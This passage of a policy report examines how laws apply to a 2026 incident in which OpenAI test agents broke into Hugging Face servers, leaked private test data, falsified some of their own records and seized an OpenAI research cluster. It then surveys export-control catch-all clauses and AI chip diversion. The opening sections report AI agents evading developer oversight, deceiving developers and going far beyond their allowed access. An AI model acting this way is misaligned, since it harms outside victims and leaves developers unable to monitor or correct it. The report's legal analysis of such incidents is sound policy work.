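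An ordinary end-use rule, such as a law forbidding people to use AI for cyberattacks, would have had trouble with this case, because OpenAI was using its models to run a test and, by its account, no human directed the attack. US federal hacking law has a similar limit, because it punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. The main problem is the knowledge test, because OpenAI held several of the relevant facts by late May but the people in charge had not put them together. The timing test is less of a problem, since a use had begun in the ordinary sense.

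The EU's high-risk rules did not apply, because no one lists attacking another company to cheat on a test as an intended purpose. It is less clear whether the rules on systemic risk applied. OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger "pre-release" model, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If it was on sale in the EU, the Code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches also covered its use in the laboratory, and a first report was due within five days of OpenAI learning of the model's role. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had a smaller part in the break-in, and their part included copying some private test data into a public dataset.

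OpenAI could argue that the internal prototype, which led the attack, was part of research and development and never reached the market. The Commission could answer that the model was running with tools on live computers, and that breaking into someone else's servers is no longer a purely internal process. OpenAI's argument seems stronger on the law's wording, while the Commission's seems stronger on its purpose. In any case, the Commission had no power to impose fines in July.

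California's SB 53 did apply, because OpenAI is a large developer and the law's duties on internal use had been in force for six months. The law required OpenAI to publish and follow a framework that covers the risk of a model getting around its developer's oversight, which is very close to what happened.

It is less certain whether OpenAI also had to report the break-in to the state. Most of the statute's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. One part of the definition requires no such harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

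Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of their own records in roughly 7% of evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. That looks like deceiving the developer. OpenAI might reply that it was running a hacking test, but the test asked the models to break into software supplied for the purpose and did not ask them to hide what they were doing. OpenAI might also deny that the risk of catastrophe had risen, though it called the incident a "warning shot". A duty to report seems more likely than not. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot easily learn whether a company has filed one.

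New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the federal framework was voluntary. When 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the company as having "released" an experimental model. A model that escapes and attacks someone may well count as released in everyday language, but under SB 53 OpenAI had not deployed the prototype, because it had not made the model available to a third party.

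The investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour during training or their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and praise the company for sharing more than a thousand complete transcripts. They also admit that, while editing, they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about that.

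After the incident, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype, delayed some training, and tightened access to its weights. These steps matter for preventing theft as well as escape. OpenAI reports that agents gained full administrator control of one of its research clusters, and a duty to secure weights should prevent a human intruder from gaining that kind of control.

### What California's suit relies on

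California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other laws.

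A public nuisance is something that endangers or disturbs a whole community. If a man stores fireworks in a shed beside a school, the state can go to court before anything explodes, even if he has never sold any. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a danger of this kind, because agents that escape can reach any computer connected to the internet. This theory can apply even if a model has not been released, has no customers and has not been put to a forbidden use.

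The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models in secure environments and watched them closely. The California Department of Justice contends under this law that the company instead ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and broke its own internal policies. Such a claim is easiest to bring against a company that has made promises, which could tempt developers to promise less. SB 53 makes that harder by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

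The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order about future tests could come before the next harm, even though the state sued four months after the last one. California courts can also reach OpenAI easily because its headquarters are in San Francisco.

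The weak point is that SB 53 does not specify how well a laboratory must isolate a model during a hacking test, so a judge without technical training may have to decide. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A separate suit partly addresses this objection. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other advocacy groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It lists other incidents from the year, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

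The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later, while OpenAI says its own alert revealed the attack on 19 July. This affects the claim about monitoring, because learning of the attack from its victim would mean OpenAI was not watching closely. The California Department of Justice also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent.

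Hugging Face could report the break-in because it happened on its own servers. When the agents took over part of OpenAI's research network, there was no outside victim to report it, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish an account.

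## How does a catch-all clause in export law work?

Governments have used end-use rules in export law for more than forty years. A catch-all clause binds the supplier before the goods leave, so it depends on what the supplier can know about the customer.

### What control lists miss

A control list names items that need an export licence whatever the buyer wants them for. Officials usually define each entry by technical performance. If a list covers machine tools that cut metal to within five thousandths of a millimetre, for example, the exporter can look up a tool's accuracy and a customs officer can check it without either guessing at the buyer's plans.

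Groups of governments agree on most of the entries on export control lists. For example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones. Evans (2014) explains in *Revising export control lists* that the system assumes officials can define the items, know whom to keep them from, and control the transfer.

Ordinary equipment is hard to fit into such a list. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius saw the problem in the seventeenth century, when he sorted goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war, and those useful in both war and peace. In 1909, governments drew up joint lists on this pattern. During the First World War they kept moving goods to the stricter lists, until almost all trade counted as contraband.

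Buyers can also use the list to avoid the controls. Nuclear and missile programmes looked specifically for items just below the listed performance, according to *Dual use export controls* (Stewart and Bauer, 2015), a study for the European Parliament. In the machine-tool example, such a buyer orders a tool accurate to six thousandths of a millimetre and accepts slightly worse parts. Officials could lower the threshold, but then every car factory that uses the less accurate tool would need a licence too. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a talk by a US Commerce Department official, put unlisted items at more than 95% of American exports. A list that included every pump and valve a weapons plant needs would also cover much ordinary trade.

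### Iraq and Libya

The United States introduced a catch-all clause for nuclear uses in the early 1980s. Nilsson traces the wider version to the period around the Gulf War of 1990–91, when officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level civilian goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Washington was relaxing its controls at the time, and the number of individual export licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 by the end of the 1990s.

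In December 1990, the US government launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the nuclear clause to chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Nilsson's explanation for the initiative fits the dates better than that of *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi 2016), which attributes it to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union dissolved a year after the initiative began.

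In the 1980s, the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, which Libya described as a medicine factory. The description was hard to disprove from a parts order, since both kinds of factory need corrosion-resistant tanks, pipes and pumps. Aoi reports that Germany tightened its law in 1990 and again in 1992, after several companies had illegally exported goods to Iraq and Libya. It sharply raised the penalties, widened the controls, and made top managers legally responsible for their companies' exports.

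A catch-all clause would probably not have stopped British companies such as Matrix Churchill from selling Iraq arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The clause only requires the exporter to ask the government for permission, and according to Aoi these companies had the government's endorsement.

The Gulf War also pushed European governments towards common rules. Goods that move freely inside a single market can leave it through whichever country has the weakest controls. The EU adopted a regulation with a catch-all clause in December 1994 and added a clause on military uses in 2000. The current version is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821.

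### One order under US law

The American catch-all clauses are in Part 744 of the EAR. Suppose a company in Ohio makes an industrial pump that is not on any control list, and a trading firm abroad orders forty.

The company has to consider what project the pumps are for. *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, the nuclear clause in the government's online eCFR, covers work on nuclear explosives, including research, as well as reactors and fuel plants that have no obligation to accept international inspection. It covers some facilities, such as those that enrich uranium, even if inspectors visit them. The company needs a licence if it knows that the pumps will be used "directly or indirectly" for any of these activities, unless the pumps are going to an exempt country. Similar clauses cover chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some drones.

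Under the regulations, the company knows something if it is sure of it or if it has "an awareness of a high probability" that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from the company's behaviour, such as consciously disregarding facts or deliberately avoiding them, which lawyers call wilful blindness. A sales manager who tells staff never to ask about the trading firm's customers cannot later use ignorance as a defence.

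The definition has been in the export regulations since 1996. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, the same concept appears in US law on foreign bribery. It applies there to companies that hire a local agent and deliberately avoid learning what the agent does with the money. In 2004, BIS proposed asking instead what a reasonable person would have known. That test would have caught careless exporters as well as evasive ones, but the older wording remained.

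BIS also gives exporters a list of warning signs called red flags. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, prints parts of the guidance that the Commerce Department had issued a few months earlier. If the company in Ohio sees no red flag, it may take the trading firm's word about the pumps. If it sees one, it has to inquire. It may ship if the answer explains the oddity, but otherwise it should hold the order, tell the department and wait. It must not block information that would normally reach it, and one employee's knowledge can count as the whole company's.

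These duties are fairly light for an honest exporter, who does not have to investigate every customer. But a dishonest customer can get around them with a good cover story, because exporters do not have to check a story that raises no red flags.

### Is-informed letters

When an exporter does not know that an export needs a licence, the government can tell it. Nilsson recalls that when the wider clauses came in, exporters complained that they did not know which buyers concerned US officials, who responded with a process for informing them. BIS can now tell an individual company, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export or for sending certain items to a certain buyer. It can also publish the buyer's name, which informs all exporters.

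Under the nuclear clause, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can notify a single company. They can do so by telephone if they send a written version within two working days. The company in Ohio could therefore hear on Monday morning that it is not allowed to ship its pumps that afternoon. A company that knows about the forbidden use needs a licence even if BIS has not notified it.

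The nuclear clause normally depends on what the exporter knows, but a letter from BIS changes the test. BIS can send one if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item in a forbidden activity or divert it to one, even if the exporter suspects nothing. It can also do so before anyone has ordered the item. BIS can therefore use letters to quickly control items that are not on any list. In June 2026, Anthropic received one about its AI models.

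The weakness is that a letter binds only the company that gets it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported complaints from firms that had lost a customer this way while competitors that had not been informed kept selling to it. Commerce officials acknowledged that they sometimes informed firms selectively and promised to improve. In the pump example, this is unfair to the company in Ohio and may not stop the weapons project, which can buy from a company in Texas.

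BIS also sends weaker warnings. JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* describes "red flag" letters, which tell a company that a customer may have passed on earlier purchases illegally. The company must then look more closely at the customer, and it may need a licence.

### The licence decision

If the company in Ohio applies for a licence, the Commerce Department refers the case to other agencies, usually the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. For a nuclear case, they consider whether the pumps suit the stated purpose and whether that purpose suits the buyer. They also consider how much the pumps would help a weapons project, whether the buyer has bought things secretly or diverted them before, and what US intelligence knows about the country's nuclear intentions. An exporter usually has no way to find out what US intelligence knows. The clause therefore works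 best when an exporter has a slight suspicion and the government has the information to confirm or dismiss it.

Part 744 also restricts what Americans do, separately from its controls on goods. An American engineer who knowingly helps a foreign missile programme can break the law even if every part comes from elsewhere. In 2021, BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* confirmed that these limits apply even when the items involved are outside the EAR.

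### Military buyers

The clauses on weapons of mass destruction name activities that few buyers engage in. Armies are much more common, and they buy many of the same goods as civilians. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* therefore applies different rules to different countries. A separate clause, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers more goods but fewer buyers.

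| Clause | Goods covered | Main countries | How officials treat applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Anything under the EAR | All but an exempt group | Case by case |
| Military, strict version | Anything under the EAR | Russia, Belarus | Refusal, except for ordinary food and medicine, which they consider case by case |
| Military, limited version | Items on a special list | China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Presumption of refusal |
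| Military intelligence | Anything under the EAR | The countries above except Nicaragua, plus others such as Iran and North Korea | Presumption of refusal |

For China, the military clause is only partly a catch-all, since it covers only goods on a special list. Without that limit, an American firm would have to worry about every box of screws that might end up in an army truck. The clause for military intelligence has no such limit, so an exporter needs a licence to send even an office chair to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The requirement depends on who the user is, regardless of what the GRU would do with the chair.

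It can also be hard for an exporter to tell who counts as a military end user. A "military end user" can be a civilian company whose work is intended to support military uses. BIS's published list of military users in China and the other countries in the limited version is not exhaustive, so an exporter that finds no match still has to judge for itself. In July 2024, BIS proposed in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* to widen these clauses and add a category of "military-support" end users. It has since extended Part 744 in other ways, most recently in a November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips.

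### The European version

Under European law, an exporter's duties depend on whether the government told it about a weapons use or it found out for itself. If a national authority tells a German pump maker that an order may be for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or a missile to carry one, the company needs a licence, as it would in the United States. If the company learns of such a purpose on its own, Article 4 requires it to notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. An American exporter with the same knowledge automatically needs a licence.

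The practical difference may be small, since the pumps stay in the warehouse either way. But the European duty produces a report that the authority can use, and the company does not have to make the legal judgement itself. Article 4 also lets each member state require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The military part of the clause applies when the destination is under an arms embargo, and it also covers parts for military goods already exported illegally.

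National authorities run the system, and Stewart and Bauer found in 2015 that they ran it very differently. One might publish a notice to all makers of a product, while another wrote privately to a single company. A notice might cover a whole country or one buyer. Some authorities acted on intelligence before any sale, and others acted after customs had stopped a shipment. An exporter in one member state could therefore need permission for an item that a competitor in another could ship freely. Stewart and Bauer were not sure that weapons programmes had exploited these differences, but they did make competition unfair, which may be why exporters complained.

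### How often governments use the clauses

Official records give only a poor idea of how often governments use catch-all clauses or what the clauses have stopped. In 2015, EU governments told one another about licence refusals but not about catch-all notices. Michel, Sánchez Cobaleda and colleagues write in *A decade of evolution of dual-use trade control concepts* that member states did not publish data on their reasons for decisions about dual-use goods. Even a full count of notices would be hard to interpret. Stewart and Bauer describe a government that issues few notices, only when it has fairly certain information, and then normally refuses the licence. Another government might issue many as a precaution and then allow most of the sales.

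The American figures have a similar gap, because Nilsson's total of under 13,000 licences combines listed and unlisted goods and so does not show what the catch-all clauses contributed. In 1994, the Office of Technology Assessment found that no company appeared to have been penalised for failing to apply for a licence when it allegedly knew of a banned project. That could mean that companies obeyed, that officials could not prove what anyone knew, or that nobody was looking hard. The licence figures also omit the best results, because if the company in Ohio dislikes the trading firm's answers and drops the order, it does not need to apply for a licence.

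The office did find that American companies had given the government important leads about suspect buyers. This is probably the clearest evidence that exporters can help, although it doesn't show that the leads prevented anyone from building a weapon. Such help depends on officials and companies talking to each other. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department is now putting more emphasis on enforcement and engaging less with industry. Exporters may then be more afraid of making mistakes and get less help avoiding them.

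### The 1994 argument over dropping the knowledge test

Congress was considering a new export law in 1994, and the Office of Technology Assessment examined whether to abolish the rules for an exporter that "knows, is informed, or has reason to know" about a weapons use. Companies had several complaints:

- They had to do the government's intelligence work, and they needed costly programmes to do it.
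- Criminal firms would never apply for a licence, and many honest ones had not heard of the rule, so the burden fell on the well informed.
- The buyer could often get the same goods from another country.

The National Association of Manufacturers wanted to replace the rules with a single published list of every controlled product, country and end user. An exporter would check an order against the list to see whether it was controlled. The United States would keep an entry only if the other main suppliers agreed to control it as effectively.

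The office saw some value in publishing names, because other governments had less intelligence and could use the American list. But a buyer who sees its name published learns that it is being watched. A front company can then change its name and address, and an investigation may collapse. Some names would be wrong, and officials could not always defend them without revealing secret sources. A list would also lag behind officials' latest information.

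Supporters of the knowledge test argued that without it a supplier could ignore signs that its goods would be used in weapons. The office gave the example of calutrons, machines for enriching uranium that Iraq had built. If a military research centre ordered parts suited to calutrons, the supplier might well understand why, but it could ship any unlisted parts without telling anyone. The test gave the government a safety net for such cases and gave companies a reason to report what they saw. Many companies also did not want to learn from the press that they had supplied a nerve gas factory.

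The companies' point about criminals is weak, since it applies to every law. Their point about foreign suppliers is better, though the office noted that partial controls can delay a poor or inexperienced buyer. The burden was probably smaller than the companies feared, because the guidance of December 1993 limited the duty for chemical, biological and missile projects to items that the project would directly employ. The office thought that exporters of toilet paper or light bulbs had nothing to worry about. Defenders also pointed to the lack of penalties as a sign that officials were reasonable, but a rule that nobody has ever enforced may also not deter much.

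The office also described some compromises. Congress could keep only the "is informed" part, so that a company would need a licence for unlisted goods only after the government notified it. Officials could still stop a sale they knew about, but they would lose the companies' reports. Alternatively, the knowledge test could apply only to a second list of products that would be significantly useful to a weapons programme. This would spare most exporters, but it would again depend on someone being able to write the list in advance.

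Neither idea replaced the American rule. Part 744 still contains both the knowledge test and the letters. The case for having both is fairly strong, because officials know things about buyers that exporters cannot, and exporters see orders that officials never hear about.

### Ten thousand orders

Even a better-drafted knowledge test would be limited by how few orders are for weapons. In an invented example, exporters of a certain pump receive 10,000 orders in a year, 20 of them for a weapons programme. They screen every order for red flags, which flags 60% of the weapons orders and wrongly flags 3% of the others.

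The screening flags 12 of the 20 weapons orders and about 299 of the 9,980 innocent ones. Of the roughly 311 flagged orders, about one in 26 is for weapons. The other 8 weapons orders pass without question.

An employee who investigates these flags will find an innocent explanation 25 times out of 26, and after a few months it would be natural to expect one. A flag also falls well short of a "high probability" of a weapons use, so the exporter can't treat every flagged customer as guilty. It has to question them, and the people behind the 12 bad orders have probably prepared their answers.

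The exporters could make the screening more sensitive. Suppose it now flags 90% of the weapons orders but also 15% of the rest. It would then flag 18 of the 20 weapons orders and about 1,497 legitimate ones. The exporters would catch six more weapons orders than before, but they would also make about 1,200 more inquiries into legitimate orders, and some honest customers will buy their pumps elsewhere.

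This gets worse when a product has more legitimate uses. Such a product has more innocent buyers, so the same false-alarm rate flags many more of them. Suspicious buyers are also harder to recognise, because almost any customer has a believable reason to want the product. The table adds these effects one at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Product | Orders | Weapons orders | Orders flagged | Share of flagged orders that are bad | Weapons orders that pass |
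|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial pump | 10,000 | 20 | 311 | 1 in 26 | 8 |
| More widely used product, same screening | 100,000 | 20 | 3,011 | 1 in 251 | 8 |
| Same product, but screening flags only 30% of bad orders | 100,000 | 20 | 3,005 | 1 in 501 | 14 |

An is-informed letter avoids much of this problem. If BIS names the trading firm, the exporter can look for one customer and ignore the other 9,999 orders. But the government first has to learn the name, and the buyer can order through a firm that BIS has never heard of.

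General-purpose AI models are an extreme case of a product with many legitimate uses. Nilsson's bakery stood out because a bakery has little use for a high-performance computer. A bakery's subscription to an AI model would not raise a red flag, because the bakery could be using it to write menus, answer customers or plan deliveries.

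## What happens when goods are diverted after sale?

A seller can screen an order only until the goods leave, and the buyer may then send them elsewhere. Goods are diverted when they reach a user, or serve a use, other than the one the buyer declared. Diversion weakens every export rule that depends on a destination or a customer. It is a particular problem for catch-all clauses, which depend on what the exporter believes will happen to the goods.

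### How goods go astray

Suppose the company in Ohio finds no red flags and ships its forty pumps to the trading firm. A weapons programme could still get them in several ways.

The trading firm may be a front company, set up to hide the real buyer. It has a name, a bank account and an office, and its order looks like any other. The goods may also pass through a transit country. A crate going from Ohio to Singapore attracts less attention than one going to Iran, and someone in Singapore can repack the pumps with new papers and send them on.

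Other diversions begin with an honest sale. A dairy buys the pumps and goes bankrupt, and its creditors sell them to whoever pays most. Or the pumps stay in a pesticide factory, and a new owner starts making ingredients for nerve gas there. A careful exporter might catch a front company lying, but the dairy and the factory told the truth when they ordered, so even perfect screening would have found nothing.

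On paper, American law covers these later steps too. The rules apply when goods move between foreign countries or change hands within one, so the dairy's creditors may need a US licence, though they have probably never heard of the requirement.

### What certificates and inspections catch

Exporters and governments often ask a buyer for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what, usually with a promise not to pass them on without permission. Officials can check whether the company exists, whether its address is a factory or a flat, and whether a firm of its size would need the quantity ordered. But the buyer who signs the certificate may have a motive to lie, so these checks mostly catch buyers who lie carelessly.

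A false certificate can still help prosecutors after goods have been diverted. In early 2025, Singapore's police investigated servers that had come from the United States and gone on to Malaysia and perhaps beyond, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) lists further fraud charges from July 2026. Lying to a seller can be a crime under Singapore's law, so the police could act without enforcing American export rules. However, they learned of the case from an anonymous tip, not from the paperwork.

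Governments also send officers to check how goods are being used. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how an end-use check works. A specialist uses shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick a risky shipment, then notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer visits the site, and a supervisor approves one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the item as the licence and the rules require. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or the business could not be found.

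An officer can see that the goods are missing or that the factory is an empty office, but cannot tell what a machine made last week or will make next year. Advance notice of the visit also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

Official figures on these checks come from that audit, from the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) on China, and from *Export Controls* (2004) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

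| Exports checked | US fiscal years | Checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed dual-use goods | 2000–02 | 428 | GAO found only "limited assurance" of proper use |
| Goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus | 2022–23 | 676 | 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable, 94 unverified |
| Goods sent to China and Hong Kong | 2020–24 | 642 | 99 still open at the audit, 23 of them never carried out |

The 642 checks in China and Hong Kong amount to one for every 14,600 of about 9.35 million exports. Most of those exports presumably needed no inspection, so this ratio exaggerates the problem. The follow-up is more worrying. In 13 cases with bad results, specialists did not put the buyer on BIS's watch list, and in five they did not open an investigation when they should have. A buyer could fail an inspection and then order again without extra scrutiny. BIS's managers learned of the overdue and missing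 checks only from the auditors.

The Russian figures don't show that about 6% of shipments go astray, because specialists chose shipments that looked risky and did not choose them consistently. One searched the previous 12 months of transactions, and another went back five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or did not use the agency's guide to choosing targets. The 94 unverified checks are also hard to interpret, because a buyer who never existed gets the same rating as a real one whose government refused a visit.

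The early figures had similar limits. FreightWaves reported GAO's finding that American officials often did not check licence conditions, and that China restricted their access to sites. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) found that BIS had not comprehensively analysed goods that left without a licence, although these made up most of the exports it controlled. Catch-all clauses are meant to find the dangerous orders among those goods.

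### SMIC and the "uniquely required" condition

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, makes chips to other companies' designs. In December 2020, BIS put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements, because of its suspected links to the Chinese military. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell SMIC anything covered by the export regulations. Officials would normally refuse a licence for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of the 10-nanometre generation or smaller, and would decide on other equipment case by case.

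A smaller number of nanometres means a newer generation of chips, with more transistors in the same area. But few machines work only for the newest generations. A chip factory prints a pattern on silicon with light, etches it, coats it and cleans it, and repeats this many times. The clearest example of a machine for the smallest chips is the one that prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Netherlands had not let it ship one to China.

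Older machines use deep ultraviolet light and can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. A factory can then shift the pattern slightly and print a second set of lines in the gaps, which leaves them 40 nanometres apart, about what a 7-nanometre chip needs. (The "7" is the name of the generation and does not measure the spacing.) The extra steps take time and spoil more chips, but TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2018.

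A machine that could print both 28-nanometre chips for cars and 7-nanometre chips for phones was therefore not uniquely required for the newer chips. A supplier could truthfully describe it as equipment for older chips. Officials could still refuse the licence, but the near-automatic refusal did not apply.

In 2022, the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, reported a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in a bitcoin-mining machine. In 2023, it found a more advanced 7-nanometre SMIC processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. These findings don't prove that any American supplier broke its licence, because SMIC may have used equipment that it bought before December 2020 or that officials had let it buy to make older chips. In either case, SMIC could have put the equipment to a different use without transferring it to another company.

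The Government Accountability Office had warned officials of this weakness in 2008, when it doubted whether the Commerce Department could ensure that China used imported chipmaking equipment as intended. Its doubts concerned a programme that let approved Chinese companies, including SMIC, buy some equipment without a licence for each order.

The SMIC case is only partly a failure of end-use control. The "uniquely required" condition described the machine, but SMIC could choose what to do with it. In October 2022, BIS added a rule based on end use, which requires a supplier to get a licence even for unlisted goods if it knows they are for a Chinese plant making advanced chips. That fits the danger better, but the supplier still has to know what happens inside the plant.

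In December 2024, BIS also added eight entries to the control list for chipmaking equipment, advanced memory and related software and technology (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It gave exporters eight new red flags to look for and allowed limited sales to less advanced plants, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

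### The May 2025 guidance on training

Since 2022, American rules have also required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could avoid this by renting the same chips over the internet from a data centre in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing power in this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

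In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on how the catch-all clauses apply to training AI models. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train a model for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance also covered data centres that already had the chips and Americans who helped with the training.

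Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents chips to a Shanghai firm to train a general-purpose chatbot. The data centre knows its customer, but it would need to know how a model that does not exist yet will be used, which even the firm may not know. If the firm sells the finished model to a missile designer two years later, the data centre will not have known this during training. The guidance did cover customers who said they wanted a model for weapons, but customers with that aim are unlikely to say so.

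### Smuggled servers and Megaspeed

Instead of renting, some buyers allegedly had servers shipped to China. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026), U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors allege that a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for itself. The servers allegedly went to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where the company had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. According to prosecutors, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, just as BIS was issuing its guidance.

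The buyer allegedly prepared false papers showing itself as the end user. When the manufacturer audited the stock in August 2025, it found thousands of non-working dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, the broker and a colleague allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies and their boxes. An inspector who counts boxes and compares serial numbers would find nothing wrong. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would be a better test. The defendants are presumed innocent.

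If the allegations are true, one of the manufacturer's senior executives was deceiving its compliance staff. Because an executive's knowledge can count as the company's, a company in that position might be treated in law as knowing about a diversion that its compliance staff had missed.

In a related case, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. Evertiq cites purchases of more than $4.8 billion over two years, while *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions deals worth $12 billion. An is-informed letter to Nvidia in 2024 could have stopped the sales sooner,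 though it might also have warned the people under investigation.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the March case. They allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed, helped send them to China, and used companies he controlled to hide whom the orders were for. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that some of the chips allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names three people as defendants but not Megaspeed. Megaspeed says that it takes its export duties very seriously and has hired a law firm to account for its chips. In February 2026, Singapore's police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed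 an offence.

Putting Megaspeed on a "no sell" list cannot stop an order placed in another company's name, though asking buyers better questions might. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers. By mid-November, the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. These charges are evidence of enforcement, but they don't show how many chips got through.

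These cases don't count against end-use rules in particular. AI chips were already on the control list, and sending them to China already required a licence. The alleged smugglers evaded rules on the item and the destination by lying about the destination. Renting chips is different because no chip has to cross a border illegally.

### The rule of November 2026

An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with both problems. Its new end-use control requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if they have "knowledge" that it will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. As usual in export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.

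This control is much easier to apply than the May 2025 guidance. An exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are, who owns them and how much computing they rent, rather than predict whether a model will help to build a missile. Indirect ownership can be difficult to trace, as the Shao allegations suggest, but contracts and company registers contain at least some of this information. Although it is called an end-use control, whether it applies depends mostly on the user and the amount of computing.

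The rule also covers a change of use by an honest buyer. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS may struggle to punish a Malaysian operator directly, but one that wants the next generation of chips has a reason to comply.

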